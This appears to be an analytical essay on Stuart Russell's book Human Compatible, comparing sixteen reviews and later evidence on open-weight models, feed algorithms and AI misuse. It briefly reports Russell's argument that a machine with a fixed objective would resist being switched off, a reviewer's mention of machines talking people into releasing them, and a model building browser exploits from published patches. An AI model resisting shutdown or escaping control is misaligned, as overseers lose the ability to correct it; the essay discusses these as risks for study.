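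The gap in hacking ability is longer and matters more for policing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, bases its estimate on tests of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two slightly older models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Once a company publicly releases a closed model with a new hacking ability, governments and software companies therefore have only about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

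After that, the developer can't withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to remove, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have accepted that they can't keep such abilities from malicious users. It would also be hard to stigmatize these models like pandemic organisms, because most have ordinary uses. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that people can adapt them to their own needs and collaborate more easily.

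Police could still concentrate on the companies that publish the most capable models, since those companies are few and easy to find. But this would take international agreement, as Russell says. On Raschka's figures, an American ban on open-weight releases would leave the gap at 93 days, because the leading model is Chinese. A Chinese ban would widen it to at most 177 days, provided Amazon's model remained available. Neither ban would remove copies that people already have.

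The remaining gap gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with better models before criminals can exploit them. This is a modest version of Bostrom's idea. However, a published repair also shows attackers where the weakness was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users had not yet received. It built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

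| Risk | Does the technical remedy apply? | What else Russell relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A villain loses control of a superintelligent machine | Yes, but only if the villain adopts it | Treaty, policing and a cultural taboo |
| State surveillance and scoring of citizens | Only if the machine gives enough weight to citizens' preferences | No specific remedy |
| Blackmail and other cybercrime | Only if the machine gives enough weight to victims' preferences | Treaty and criminal law |
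| Deepfakes and bot armies | Only if the machine gives enough weight to the preferences of those deceived | Law, professional standards and codes of conduct |
| Algorithms that change their users | Yes, if they serve users as well as the platform | Regulation of manipulative designs |
| Autonomous weapons | It could reduce accidents, but a loyal weapon would still carry out a massacre | Treaty, with checks by manufacturers |
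| Enfeeblement | Partly, since people can overrule the machine | Culture |

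## What reviewers picked out and how much weight they gave it

Russell leaves most of these other risks to treaties, policing and culture, none of which will do much unless people take the risks seriously. Early reviews of the book give a rough idea of how seriously its first readers took them.

### Sixteen reviews

The sixteen reviews compared below date from roughly the book's first sixteen months. They are a convenience sample of free reviews from four kinds of outlet. The sample leaves out the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, which charge for access, and also misses others, such as David Leslie's critical review in *Nature*. The *Financial Times* headline was about whether people can keep control over a superintelligence, but a headline is not enough to classify the review.

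Four of the reviews come from newspapers, magazines and news sites. Ian Sample reviewed the book for *The Guardian*, the computer scientist John Gilbey for *Times Higher Education* and Ben Dickson for the technology site TechTalks. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) appeared in *Physics Today*. Three more reviews serve the book trade: Jim Hahn's in *Library Journal*, an unsigned notice in *Kirkus Reviews* and a longer piece from the bookseller Porchlight. Two come from religious sources, Mark Vernon's in the *Church Times* and one from the interfaith group AI and Faith.

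The other seven appeared on blogs and forums, mostly for readers with a technical interest in AI. Scott Alexander reviewed the book on Slate Star Codex (*Book Review*, 2020), and the economist Robin Hanson reviewed it on Overcoming Bias (*Russell’s Human Compatible*). Rohin Shah summarised it in the Alignment Newsletter for people already familiar with AI safety. Turner (2019) wrote *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* after two summers at Russell's research centre. The last three are *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, and *Human compatible book review* by the data scientist Lovelace (2021).

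In the table, "main" means the reviewer presents the theme as the most important danger. "Lesser" means the reviewer gives it more than a sentence or offers their own judgement of it. "Passing" means the reviewer only names it or sums it up in a sentence. Persuasion includes content-selection algorithms. Sample applies "grim" to the misuse chapter as a whole, so his entry has no grade in the first two columns.

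| Review | Kind | Surveillance or persuasion | Autonomous weapons | Enfeeblement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian (Sample) | Press | Chapter "grim" | Chapter "grim" | Main |
| Times Higher Education (Gilbey) | Press | Lesser | Lesser | Lesser |
| TechTalks (Dickson) | Press | Lesser | Lesser | None |
| Dihal | Press | None | None | None |
| Library Journal (Hahn) | Book trade | Lesser | Lesser | None |
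| Kirkus | Book trade | Passing | Passing | None |
| Porchlight | Book trade | Lesser | Passing | Lesser |
| Church Times (Vernon) | Religious | None | None | Main |
| AI and Faith | Religious | None | None | None |
| Slate Star Codex (Alexander) | Blog or forum | Lesser | Passing | None |
| Overcoming Bias (Hanson) | Blog or forum | Lesser | Lesser | None |
| Rohin Shah | Blog or forum | Lesser | Passing | Passing |
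| Turner | Blog or forum | None | None | None |
| Bayesian Investor | Blog or forum | None | None | None |
| *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* | Blog or forum | Lesser | None | None |
| Lovelace | Blog or forum | None | None | None |

None of the sixteen reviewers treats surveillance, persuasion or weapons as the main danger. Two put dependence on machines first, and eleven don't mention it. The grades measure how much attention reviewers gave a theme, not whether they agreed with it. Alexander and Hanson mostly dispute the misuse themes they discuss.

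Five of the sixteen reviews (31%) mention enfeeblement. If the sixteen were a random sample of all reviews of the book, that figure would be compatible with a true share between about 14% and 56%. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Sixteen reviews therefore can't show how reviewers in general ranked these risks. They are more useful for showing which of Russell's arguments reviewers included in their summaries, and in what form.

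### Dependence as the main danger

Sample calls the misuse chapter grim, but he reads the danger as "less an abrupt destruction of the species, more an inexorable enfeeblement". This reverses Russell's ranking of the risks. Russell mainly fears an end like the suffocation in his oceans example, and he discusses enfeeblement in only part of the last four pages.

It is a much better account of what Russell fears if his own research succeeds. Chapter 10 supposes that provably beneficial machines work, and enfeeblement is one of the two dangers that remain. A reader convinced by the technical proposal could reasonably finish the book more worried about people becoming dependent on machines than about machines pursuing the wrong objective. The order of the chapters may also have drawn attention to dependence, because it is the last danger the book discusses.

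Gilbey's review in *Times Higher Education* also ends with enfeeblement. He describes a possible endgame in which humanity loses its autonomy to a global AI "that we have lost the ability to manage", and mentions Forster's story and Russell's view that the remedy is probably cultural. But his wording makes enfeeblement a control problem. That fits Forster's story, in which people can no longer make the Machine obey, better than Russell's version, in which the machines still obey and people stop bothering to learn. Gilbey also makes the cultural remedy sound gentler than it is in the book. He says it will take engagement, education and deliberation, but leaves out the book's mentions of Sparta and of engineering human preferences on a global scale.

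Porchlight's reviewer comes closer to Russell's airline example, worrying that people will end up serving a technical infrastructure they no longer fully understand and will be helpless when a glitch or cyberattack stops it. The reviewer's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped out $1 trillion on the New York Stock Exchange in a few minutes. The reviewer says that the only solution was to shut down the exchange, and that people still don't understand the crash very well.

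This is a good example of lost understanding, but only a partial one of enfeeblement. People could still turn the system off and do without it for a while, and Russell fears a time when they can't. The traders also didn't lose a skill, because nobody had ever been able to follow markets at that speed.

Vernon's "real fear" is that dependence will make people forget what it means to be human, which is further from Russell's concern with skills. Shah stays closest to the book but covers enfeeblement in a single sentence, writing that once AI is better than people at every task, people may delegate everything to it and lose their autonomy.

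Gilbey, Vernon, Shah and Porchlight's reviewer all leave out the tragedy of the commons. Without it, enfeeblement looks like a failure of character or attention that each person could avoid with effort. Porchlight's reviewer does open with Russell's starting point, the way people have handed down knowledge through speech and books, and calls the prospect of passing it to machines "both incredibly exciting and potentially catastrophic", but doesn't go on to Russell's argument that people might then stop learning it themselves.

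Reviewers noticed Russell's chapter on work, which could have supplied the missing connection. Dickson quotes Russell's prediction that automation will push wages below the poverty line for people who can't compete for the remaining skilled jobs. Hahn lists workforce automation, alongside weapons and surveillance, as a sign of conflict to come. Neither mentions that Russell also asks what people would still strive for once machines did all the work.

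### Whether present misuse points to conflict with machines

Hahn gives the misuse chapter more weight than any other reviewer does. The roughly 150-word review in *Library Journal* devotes about a third of its length to the chapter and calls it a "keystone". Alexander, by contrast, guesses that Russell meant it as "an irrelevant middle chapter".

Most of Human Compatible doesn't depend on chapter 4, which covers misuse. Russell's argument that a machine with a fixed objective will resist being switched off starts from the machine's task, and would work just as well in a world without secret police or military drones. Someone could skip chapter 4 and follow chapters 5 to 9 without much trouble. The chapter matters more to chapter 10, where Russell admits that his design can't stop people who refuse to use it.

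Hahn sees autonomous weapons, surveillance and automation as "harbingers" of a future in which superintelligent machines and people are at odds. The book supports this only in part. Automation may be a sign that superintelligence is on the way, since each new ability is some evidence that machines are becoming more capable. But a surveillance system that finds dissidents for the police is working as its owner intended. More such systems would show that governments are willing to abuse AI, and would provide very little evidence about whether it will turn against them.

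Russell himself connects autonomous weapons to superintelligence by saying that a superintelligent machine already in conflict with people could take over existing weapons. Stockpiles would then make the conflict worse, but they would not be a sign that it was coming.

Shah's summary more carefully distinguishes the dangers of AI that people can control from the danger of losing control, and this is the better reading of the book. Shah introduces surveillance, weapons, blackmail and fake news as problems that arise "even with AI that does what its owner wants", then covers enfeeblement in the same paragraph. In the next paragraph, Shah points out that all this assumes people can control AI, and only then turns to the gorilla problem.

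Content-selection algorithms are the strongest case for Hahn's view, though Hahn's review doesn't mention them. They are already in use, and on Russell's account they do harm by pursuing a badly chosen objective, as he fears superintelligent machines will. Dickson makes this connection. He lists persuasion, weapons and unemployment as threats the field already faces, and says that dealing with them would not remove the need to discuss superintelligence. He later returns to recommendation systems, which maximise clicks and screen time whatever the harm to people, and expects such problems to grow as algorithms get better at their tasks. He writes that the same flaw in a superintelligent machine would eventually lead it to sacrifice the human race.

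### Which arguments survived

Reviewers gave more weight to persuasion than to surveillance, probably because most readers had used social media and few had been watched by secret police. Porchlight's reviewer quotes at length the passage in which Russell blames content-selection algorithms for a resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO. The reviewer grants that it may seem harsh to blame social media for all this, but asks whether any of it would be happening without social media. This is a weak argument, because fascism first rose before social media existed. The reviewer doesn't mention Russell's endnote on which kinds of algorithm might have this effect, which limits the claim considerably.

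Shah repeats the mechanism as fact, writing that users "are pushed to become more extreme in their political views", but says only that the algorithms have "arguably" done much damage. Shah places the example under badly specified objectives, where Russell first puts it, and not under misuse. This placement may be why technical readers who passed quickly over chapter 4 still took an interest in the example.

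*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?* has the most original treatment. The reviewer asks how it can be permissible to make someone who prefers A to B prefer B instead. Russell complains that voters contribute about one byte of information every few years, and that the government then acts as it likes until the next election. The reviewer applies this to technology companies, which may act on behalf of two billion users after each has clicked once to accept the terms and conditions. The comparison is good, and it shows how a user's consent to being influenced might be formally valid and still mean almost nothing, a problem that Russell's list of remedies for false information passes over.

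The same reviewer asks why people allow each other to pursue their own goals at everyone else's expense if they would forbid a machine to do so. This question is close to the problem of misuse, but the reviewer gives no examples of misuse. A commenter replied that designers can decide what goes inside a machine but can only control a person's external circumstances, which is roughly why Russell relies on policing to deal with Dr. Evil.

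Reviewers mostly mention surveillance only as an item in a list. Hahn, Gilbey, Alexander, Shah and Porchlight's reviewer all name it, but none explains Russell's argument that software removes the need for a huge staff to listen and read. Gilbey does add that "massive surveillance grids" and autonomous weapons need more fundamental consideration across society than uses such as medical diagnosis. The *Kirkus* reviewer covers all of AI's misuses in one parenthesis, "automated blackmail, autonomous weapons", just after another that mentions home robots for the elderly and tutoring for children.

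Reviewers gave Russell's argument about weapons the least weight. Eight reviewers in the table name autonomous weapons, but only Dickson reports that they are scalable and could therefore become weapons of mass destruction, and he does so in one phrase, without explaining why scale matters. None of the eight discusses *Slaughterbots*, the film Russell helped make to convey the argument. Alexander comes closest, joking that his blog appears next to "slaughterbot" in the book's index.

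### The reviews that left all three out

Five reviewers mention none of these themes. Of these, Lovelace comes closest, briefly mentioning rogue researchers. Dihal praises Russell's treatment of present-day ethical issues and quotes his joke about innovation in "the malfeasance sector", but she gives algorithmic injustice as her example of an issue more pressing than superintelligence. She belongs among the reviewers who wanted more attention to present harms, even though the table lists her as mentioning none of the three themes.

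AI and Faith's reviewer reads the book as being about hubris, the belief that people are wise enough to specify exactly what an extremely powerful machine should pursue. The review compares this to Adam and Eve's wish to be like God. This is a thoughtful reading of the control problem, but it leaves out deliberate misuse, such as by a secret policeman, where the harm doesn't come from badly specified goals.

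Turner moves quickly to Russell's research agenda. He doubts that a machine could reliably pick out the person whose preferences it should learn, and worries that the approach depends on getting one component after another nearly right. Both objections are about whether the machine would serve its user at all, which it would have to do before misuse became a problem.

The Bayesian Investor post also omits the three themes, but it is the only one of the sixteen known to discuss Russell's section on policing. Russell fears that people would end up in bunkers while good and bad machines fought. The blogger replies that Bostrom's proposal assumes one machine, or a coalition of them, far stronger than any newcomer, so there would be hardly any battle. The blogger expects something more like Stuxnet, the computer worm that quietly sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

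He then asks what the alternative is. If fights between AI systems endanger bystanders, somebody must guarantee that nobody ever builds a bad one, and he sees no sign that Russell has a plan for that. This is a little unfair, because Russell proposes international policing and approved designs, though neither amounts to a guarantee. The reply also depends heavily on how much stronger the defender is than the attacker. A defender only a few months ahead, the lead Raschka measured over downloadable models in 2026, couldn't count on winning so quietly.

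### Differences between kinds of outlet

Grouping the reviews by outlet gives the following counts. The first two columns leave out *The Guardian*, because Sample's entry there has no grade.

| Kind of outlet | Mention surveillance or persuasion | Mention weapons | Mention enfeeblement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Book trade | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Religious | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
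| Blogs and forums | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Book-trade reviews mentioned misuse most consistently, probably more because of their format than because of the reviewers' opinions. These short notices describe a book's contents for librarians and booksellers, and weapons and blackmail are easy to list. *Kirkus* mentions two misuses without suggesting that they matter much.

Enfeeblement seems to have interested general and religious reviewers more than technical ones. Four of the nine reviews outside the blogs and forums mention it, compared with one of the seven on them. But this difference could easily be chance, since five mentions spread at random across the sixteen reviews would leave the blogs and forums with one or none about 23% of the time.

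If the difference is real, the most likely explanation is the reviews' intended readers. Shah says the summary skips large portions of the book that people familiar with AI safety would find less useful. Turner also offers a "main course" for those who already know the basic arguments, and it consists entirely of Russell's technical agenda. Specialists had waited years for a detailed account of that agenda, while commenting on E. M. Forster took no specialist knowledge. The disagreements Shah lists concern how AI research will progress, whether the right objective is enough to make a machine safe, and whether laws or social pressure could restrain machines that serve selfish owners. Shah neither endorses nor disputes Russell's claim that people will stop learning what machines already know.

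## Reviewers who disputed the book's order of priorities

Other reviewers challenged Russell's priorities or his grounds for them. Most of their objections were that present harms deserve more weight than future ones, that the evidence for present harms is thin, or that the remedies for them are underdeveloped. Russell could hardly have written more about present harms, as some reviewers wanted, without giving those who doubted the evidence more to attack. Robin Hanson's main objection was instead that it is too early for the large change Russell wants in AI research.

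### The creature or its creator

David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the book for *Nature* in October 2019. He thinks the book's argument depends on whether the problem is to control the creature or its creator, a contrast he takes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Leslie writes that the real control problem is "reining in the triumphalist creators" who may be building ever more autonomous machines on a misguided idea of intelligence.

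Leslie says that Russell "incisively discusses" the misuses of AI, and he praises the book's emphasis on ethics. He objects that Russell then treats a doubtful danger, rather than these present harms, as the main one. He also thinks Russell neglects the good that AI already does, for example in detecting disease and responding to disasters.

Like the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Leslie doubts that superintelligence is coming. He finds Russell's account of intelligence inconsistent, because Russell defines it as acting to achieve one's objectives and then comes close to admitting that this isn't enough. Leslie struggles to see any intelligence in Russell's examples, such as a machine that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs quickly. These doubts are separate from his point about human power. If superintelligence is impossible, the control problem disappears, but a secret police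 force with face recognition is no less dangerous.

The complaint about the definition is only half right. Russell does define intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives, but he does so on page 9 to explain what went wrong with AI. He thinks researchers were wrong to build machines that pursue their own objectives, and he wants machines that pursue people's objectives instead.

Wiener's work supports both Leslie and Russell. The introduction to an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes Wiener's view that the danger lies in "what man makes of" the machine, which is close to Leslie's position. On page 137 Russell emphasises Wiener's later conclusion that people can't define their true purposes correctly and completely. He then quotes Wiener's 1964 remark that technical limitations had protected people from "the full destructive impact of human folly". This remark suits either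 reading, since the folly could be a careless request or a wicked one.

Russell also criticizes the creators. On page 252 he complains that a "bunch of dudes chugging Red Bull" at a software company can release an upgrade that affects billions of people with no outside oversight. On page 249 he writes that in far too many countries government is simply a way for one group to impose its will on others. The complaint about software companies is part of his case for regulating them, with approved designs and rules against manipulation, but the remark about governments leads to no comparable proposal.

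Russell's best argument for working on the control problem early is about preparation time. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he writes on page 151, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. If superintelligence is 50 years away and the control problem needs 30 years of research, work has to begin within 20 years. This is a good reason not to postpone the research, but it doesn't put control ahead of surveillance, for which there is no preparation time left. To rank control first, Russell also needs his claim that losing control could end human history. Leslie can reject that claim only by relying on his doubts about superintelligence, so his ranking depends on those doubts, although his concern about human power does not.

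### How good the evidence is

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on Slate Star Codex in January 2020, agrees with Russell about superintelligence. He discusses three parts of the book: the debate about AI risk and Russell's research programme, both of which he admires, and the chapter on misuse. He finds some of the misuses "pretty worrying" without saying which. He disputes four of the six he lists, so he presumably means the other two, surveillance and drones.

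| Harm | Alexander's view in January 2020 | Evidence in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Not disputed | The Stasi's record, and the data companies already collect |
| Autonomous weapons | Not disputed | The Harop, and a test of 103 small drones |
| Social media algorithms | Studies find little or no radicalising effect | A mechanism, but no data |
| Deepfakes | No serious harm so far | A television programme about a different kind of deception |
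| Algorithmic bias | Nobody has shown that algorithms are more biased than people | Mathematical results and some examples |
| Job losses | The evidence suggests they aren't happening | Mixed statistics |

Alexander cites a study in which using social media did not increase support for right-wing populism. People who used online media more were, if anything, less likely to support populists, though he warns readers about such correlations. He also mentions studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers and may have moderated them. Some people had told him that YouTube's earlier algorithms were much worse, and the studies didn't cover those.

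Russell's text is weakest here, and Alexander is right to object, because it presents a plausible hypothesis as an established fact. On page 9 Russell blames the algorithms for a resurgence of fascism, and on page 138 he writes that they "wrought havoc on society", but he cites no measurements in either place. His note to the first passage only discusses which kinds of algorithm might change their users. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, calls the claim bold and surprising.

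But the studies Alexander cites don't refute the hypothesis either. Comparing heavy and light social media users can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of everything else they see there. Also, Russell's mechanism makes people more predictable, which need not make them more right-wing. Researchers have since run trials on real users, which are better evidence than either man had.

Alexander thinks the alarm about deepfakes is even less justified. They had been available for a couple of years, and he knew of no result worse than teenagers using them to make pornography. He asks why a forged video should be more dangerous than a forged photograph or document, since a commander who might obey a fake video of the president ordering a nuclear strike might also obey a fake memo.

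On page 106 Russell claims that such videos "can induce unshakeable beliefs in things that never happened". His note refers to a 2012 programme by the British illusionist Derren Brown, in which one unsuspecting person came to believe that meteors were destroying the world. Russell calls this a low-tech example, and it isn't evidence of how often fake videos deceive people. His better argument is about quantity. Skilled forgers could always produce a few convincing fakes, but he expected software to let almost anyone make them from a verbal description. Alexander doesn't answer that by comparing the technology with Photoshop, and two quiet years at the start of a technology are weak evidence of what happens when it becomes cheap. He also treats the pornography too lightly, since it can do serious harm to the people it depicts.

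Alexander and Russell hardly disagree about algorithmic bias. He says the best-known examples come down to conflicting definitions of "unbiased" that no algorithm could satisfy at once, and Russell reports the same result on page 129.

An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 borrowers in one group would default on a loan, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, software flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. Both of these accuracy rates are the same for the two groups, but the software wrongly flags 20% of the reliable borrowers in the first group (10 of 50) and only 5% in the second (4 of 80).

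On jobs, Alexander observes that automation ought to be destroying them but doesn't seem to be. Russell concedes on page 117 that attempts to measure the effects are "generally inconclusive", and he has an explanation for why the losses might come late. He asks readers to imagine housepainters with wider and wider brushes. With a brush one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of years of labour, so nobody employs painters. Better brushes make painting affordable and create jobs. Once most people who want a painted house have one, further improvements only reduce the number of painters:

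painters employed = houses painted ÷ houses each painter can paint

With some invented numbers:

- narrow brushes: 100 houses ÷ 1 each = 100 painters
- rollers: 40,000 houses ÷ 20 each = 2,000 painters
- teams of robots: 100,000 houses ÷ 2,000 each = 50 painters

Someone who looked at employment figures when painters used rollers would conclude that technology creates jobs. Russell thinks bank tellers followed the same curve of rising and then falling employment. Their number in the United States roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010, despite cash machines, but about 100,000 lost their jobs over the next six years. A lack of job losses in 2020 therefore doesn't show that Russell was wrong about later decades. It doesn't show that he was right either, because total employment can keep growing while one occupation after another declines.

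Alexander admits that a careful reader will find most of his objections already in the book. This is true of jobs and bias, where Russell puts the caveats in the main text, but less true of social media, where the caveat is in an endnote almost 300 pages later. Russell gives no caveat about deepfakes.

### Why Russell could not satisfy both sides

Alexander is bothered by how Russell uses the present harms of AI. Most readers in 2019 had already heard that AI was causing trouble, so Russell could present superintelligence as more of the same and make a strange idea seem normal. Alexander admires the technique but fears it will backfire. If the panic about deepfakes comes to look silly, people in 2040 may ask why they should believe the same scientists about superintelligence.

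He half dismisses this fear himself, since the public seldom punishes anyone for being wrong. A commenter, Zack M. Davis, replied with a better reason for accuracy, which is that when writers report the evidence that actually convinced them, readers can combine it with whatever else they know and make up their own minds.

Leslie and Alexander therefore want opposite changes, since Leslie thinks present harms are the real problem and Alexander would like Russell to depend on them less. More pages about social media and fake videos would have moved the book towards Leslie's priorities but added to the claims that Alexander considers unsupported. Cutting those subjects would have exposed Russell to less of Alexander's criticism, but left him with even less to say about the companies that worry Leslie.

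Alexander argues that an extreme prediction about the distant future can be easier to defend than a modest claim about the present. He thinks runaway warming is more likely to boil the world in a hundred years than San Francisco is to reach 75 degrees tomorrow, when the forecast is 59. This argument works well against claims that the evidence rules out, but the evidence in January 2020 didn't rule out harm from deepfakes or content-selection algorithms. There was just little evidence that they had done much harm so far, and the same is true of superintelligence.

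Russell could have answered part of both Alexander's and Leslie's objections by writing more about surveillance and drones and qualifying his claims about social media. Alexander doesn't dispute Russell's concerns about surveillance or drones, and both technologies give power to the sort of people Leslie wants to restrain.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, wants to lower the priority of the control problem without raising that of anything else. Russell approvingly quotes Alexander's joke that both sceptics and believers want a couple of bright people to start work on the problem and nobody to panic. Hanson begins by replying that Russell is asking for much more than that. He says Russell really wants AI and related fields to give up fixed objectives altogether and have machines act on a constantly updated model of everyone's preferences about everything.

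Hanson thinks Russell comes nowhere near justifying so large a change, because nobody knows how machines in the distant future will be organised. They might be many small services, as the engineer Eric Drexler has suggested, none of which could affect the whole world. Engineers have nearly always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent its failures. Hanson compares Russell's warning to one about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when the sensible response would have been to save resources and learn more.

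Russell uses nuclear physics to make the opposite point, that a breakthrough can come soon after a leading expert dismisses it. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out on a walk. Nobody could have done anything useful about nuclear weapons in 1500, but by 1933 it was almost too late to delay any further.

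Russell's own forecasts made 2019 look closer to 1500. Hanson quotes him as putting superintelligence roughly eighty years away and expecting it to take several major breakthroughs. But Hanson's reason for waiting was that nobody had a design to examine. That reason had become much weaker by late 2026, when anyone could download a model that could build working attacks on a web browser.

Hanson is also less worried than Russell about robots that serve only their owners. He argues that if nearly everyone has such a robot, the other robots will watch for theft and queue-jumping and work together to discourage it. Clever robot servants would then cause no more cheating than clever human servants do. This is a fair answer to the case of Harriet and her robot if the robots are about equally capable, but a poor one to a police state, whose machines could be far better than anything its citizens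 owned. Robots that constantly watched each other's owners would also be a surveillance system.

Hanson's remaining disagreements concern claims he treats as less central. He quotes Russell as saying that machines that can decide to kill people are a bad idea, and asks whether this is always so, since machines might make fewer mistakes about whom to kill. On page 112, however, Russell introduces those words with "You may think it's pretty obvious that" and then moves directly to his argument about scale, which Hanson doesn't address. If soldiers kill the wrong person in 10% of 1,000 attacks and machines do so in 2% of 50,000, the soldiers kill 100 people by mistake and the machines kill 1,000. A lower error rate also wouldn't prevent deliberate massacres.

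Hanson's point about mental security is better. Laws against lies and fraud have always run into subtle borderline cases, and he doesn't expect AI to make these much easier to decide. He also says people often prefer to deal with lies by other means. Russell mostly agrees in practice, since he relies on trained fact-checkers, codes of conduct and websites that make fake reviews expensive. That leaves it unclear what a right to mental security would add, or whom anyone could sue for violating it.

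Hanson also objects that Russell writes about jobs after admitting that he isn't qualified to. Hanson thinks writers need some special insight to comment on a topic, even an important one. But Russell does have expertise on one part of the question, what machines will be able to do, and he mostly cites economists on wages and employment.

### Unfinished remedies

Vernon fears that people who depend on machines will forget what it means to be human, so he asks what Russell would do about it. In *AI and forgetting being human*, he quotes Russell's statement that people "will need to become good at being human" and complains that Russell gives little sense of what that could entail.

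On page 122, the phrase is part of Russell's plan for people to earn a living by helping each other. He mentions music, literature, conversation, gardening, food and video games, and imagines "life architects" who would help people plan their lives. So he says more than Vernon allows. But he lists occupations without explaining what makes a life go well, which he leaves to future research.

More research might not satisfy Vernon anyway. Russell concludes on page 123 that happiness should be an engineering discipline, though he grants that this sounds odd. Vernon would probably see happiness engineering as part of the problem, because he thinks AI research already reduces intelligence to decision-making and has no place for the imagination of Jane Austen or Bach, or for the visions of Hildegard and Dante.

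Vernon also doubts that anyone will build machines that remain unsure of their purpose. People find such doubt hard to live with, he says, and those rich enough to build AI tend to have clearly specified goals of their own. Russell could answer that only the machine has to be uncertain. An owner who knows exactly what he wants may still prefer a machine that checks before it acts. But he may have little patience with one that also considers other people's wishes.

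Lovelace, a data scientist who works on transport planning, gives the book five stars out of five but ends with a reservation. He writes that even if developers follow Russell's principles "to the letter", dangers would remain, from rogue researchers to superintelligent machines that talk people into releasing them. Of these, the principles fail to address only the rogue researchers. A machine that wanted only to satisfy human preferences would have no reason to trick its way out of human control, so if one did, somebody must have implemented the principles badly.

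Russell concedes the point about rogues in his pages on misuse, and he describes a real rogue on page 156. Biologists had long agreed not to alter human genes in ways that children would inherit, and more than fifty countries had banned the practice. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui said he had edited the genes of three embryos, at least two of which had already become babies. The news caused an outcry in many countries, and the scientist seemed to be under house arrest when Russell was writing.

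The ban failed to stop one determined person, but Russell considers it almost completely successful because the research did not move underground or to countries without rules. He warns that the comparison with AI is limited. Gene editing needs specialised equipment and human subjects, and regulators already watch that branch of medicine closely. A rogue programmer faces none of these constraints, and others can copy the program as soon as it works.

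Even honest developers might not adopt Russell's principles. The Bayesian Investor post argues that his approach would probably require a fairly large departure from the usual way of building AI, because nobody knows how to give a machine an objective as abstract as satisfying preferences it has to infer. The blogger puts the chance that Russell's rules are a good solution at about 5% or 10%, which he considers high enough to justify a fair amount of research.

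Russell can reply that his remedy for the control problem was unfinished too. He admits on page 251 that he had no recommendation on control that a government could put into practice. He says a law requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would mean nothing, because those terms had no precise definitions and engineers had no accepted method for meeting them. Some of the other risks were easier to act on. Governments could have started negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, modeled on the chemical weapons treaty, without waiting for any scientific discovery.

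## Experiments on persuasion and on the loss of skill

Scott Alexander was right in 2020 that Russell had a mechanism for social media's harm but no data. Hardly anyone had better data, because few people outside the platforms could change what users saw. Researchers have since run randomised experiments on real feeds, on conversations with chatbots and on people learning with AI. These experiments bear on the book's claims that software changes people's minds, and does it better by tailoring its messages to each person, and that people lose skill when machines do the work.

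### Changing the feed

Before the US presidential election of 2020, Meta let a team that included outside academics alter the feeds of consenting users. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) compared users who kept the ordinary content-selection algorithm with users who saw the newest posts first for three months. Users without the algorithm spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But their political knowledge, their views on issues and their dislike of the other party did not measurably change.

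In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues describe a related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users. They reduced the content some users saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Eight measures of political attitudes, including extremity and belief in false claims, barely changed.

These results are awkward for Russell. If the algorithm had been making people more extreme week by week, three months without it should have made some difference. But most participants had used Facebook for years, so the algorithm might already have done any damage. Their friends, newspapers and politicians were also still exposed to it. Critics later pointed out in *Science* that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed probably contained less misinformation than usual.

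An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, is a reason to take the point about earlier damage seriously. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned about 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Those who moved the other way did not become less conservative. The researchers suggest that the algorithm showed users conservative activists, whom they chose to follow and kept following after leaving the algorithmic feed. If Facebook works at all like this, switching its algorithm off in 2020 was a poor way to measure the algorithm's earlier effects.

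Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on X without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* describes their browser extension, which used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed. They tested it on 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer such posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The effect is small, though the researchers compare it to about three years of change in the United States as a whole. Nobody knows whether it lasts, or whether a year of such posts would have a larger effect than ten days.

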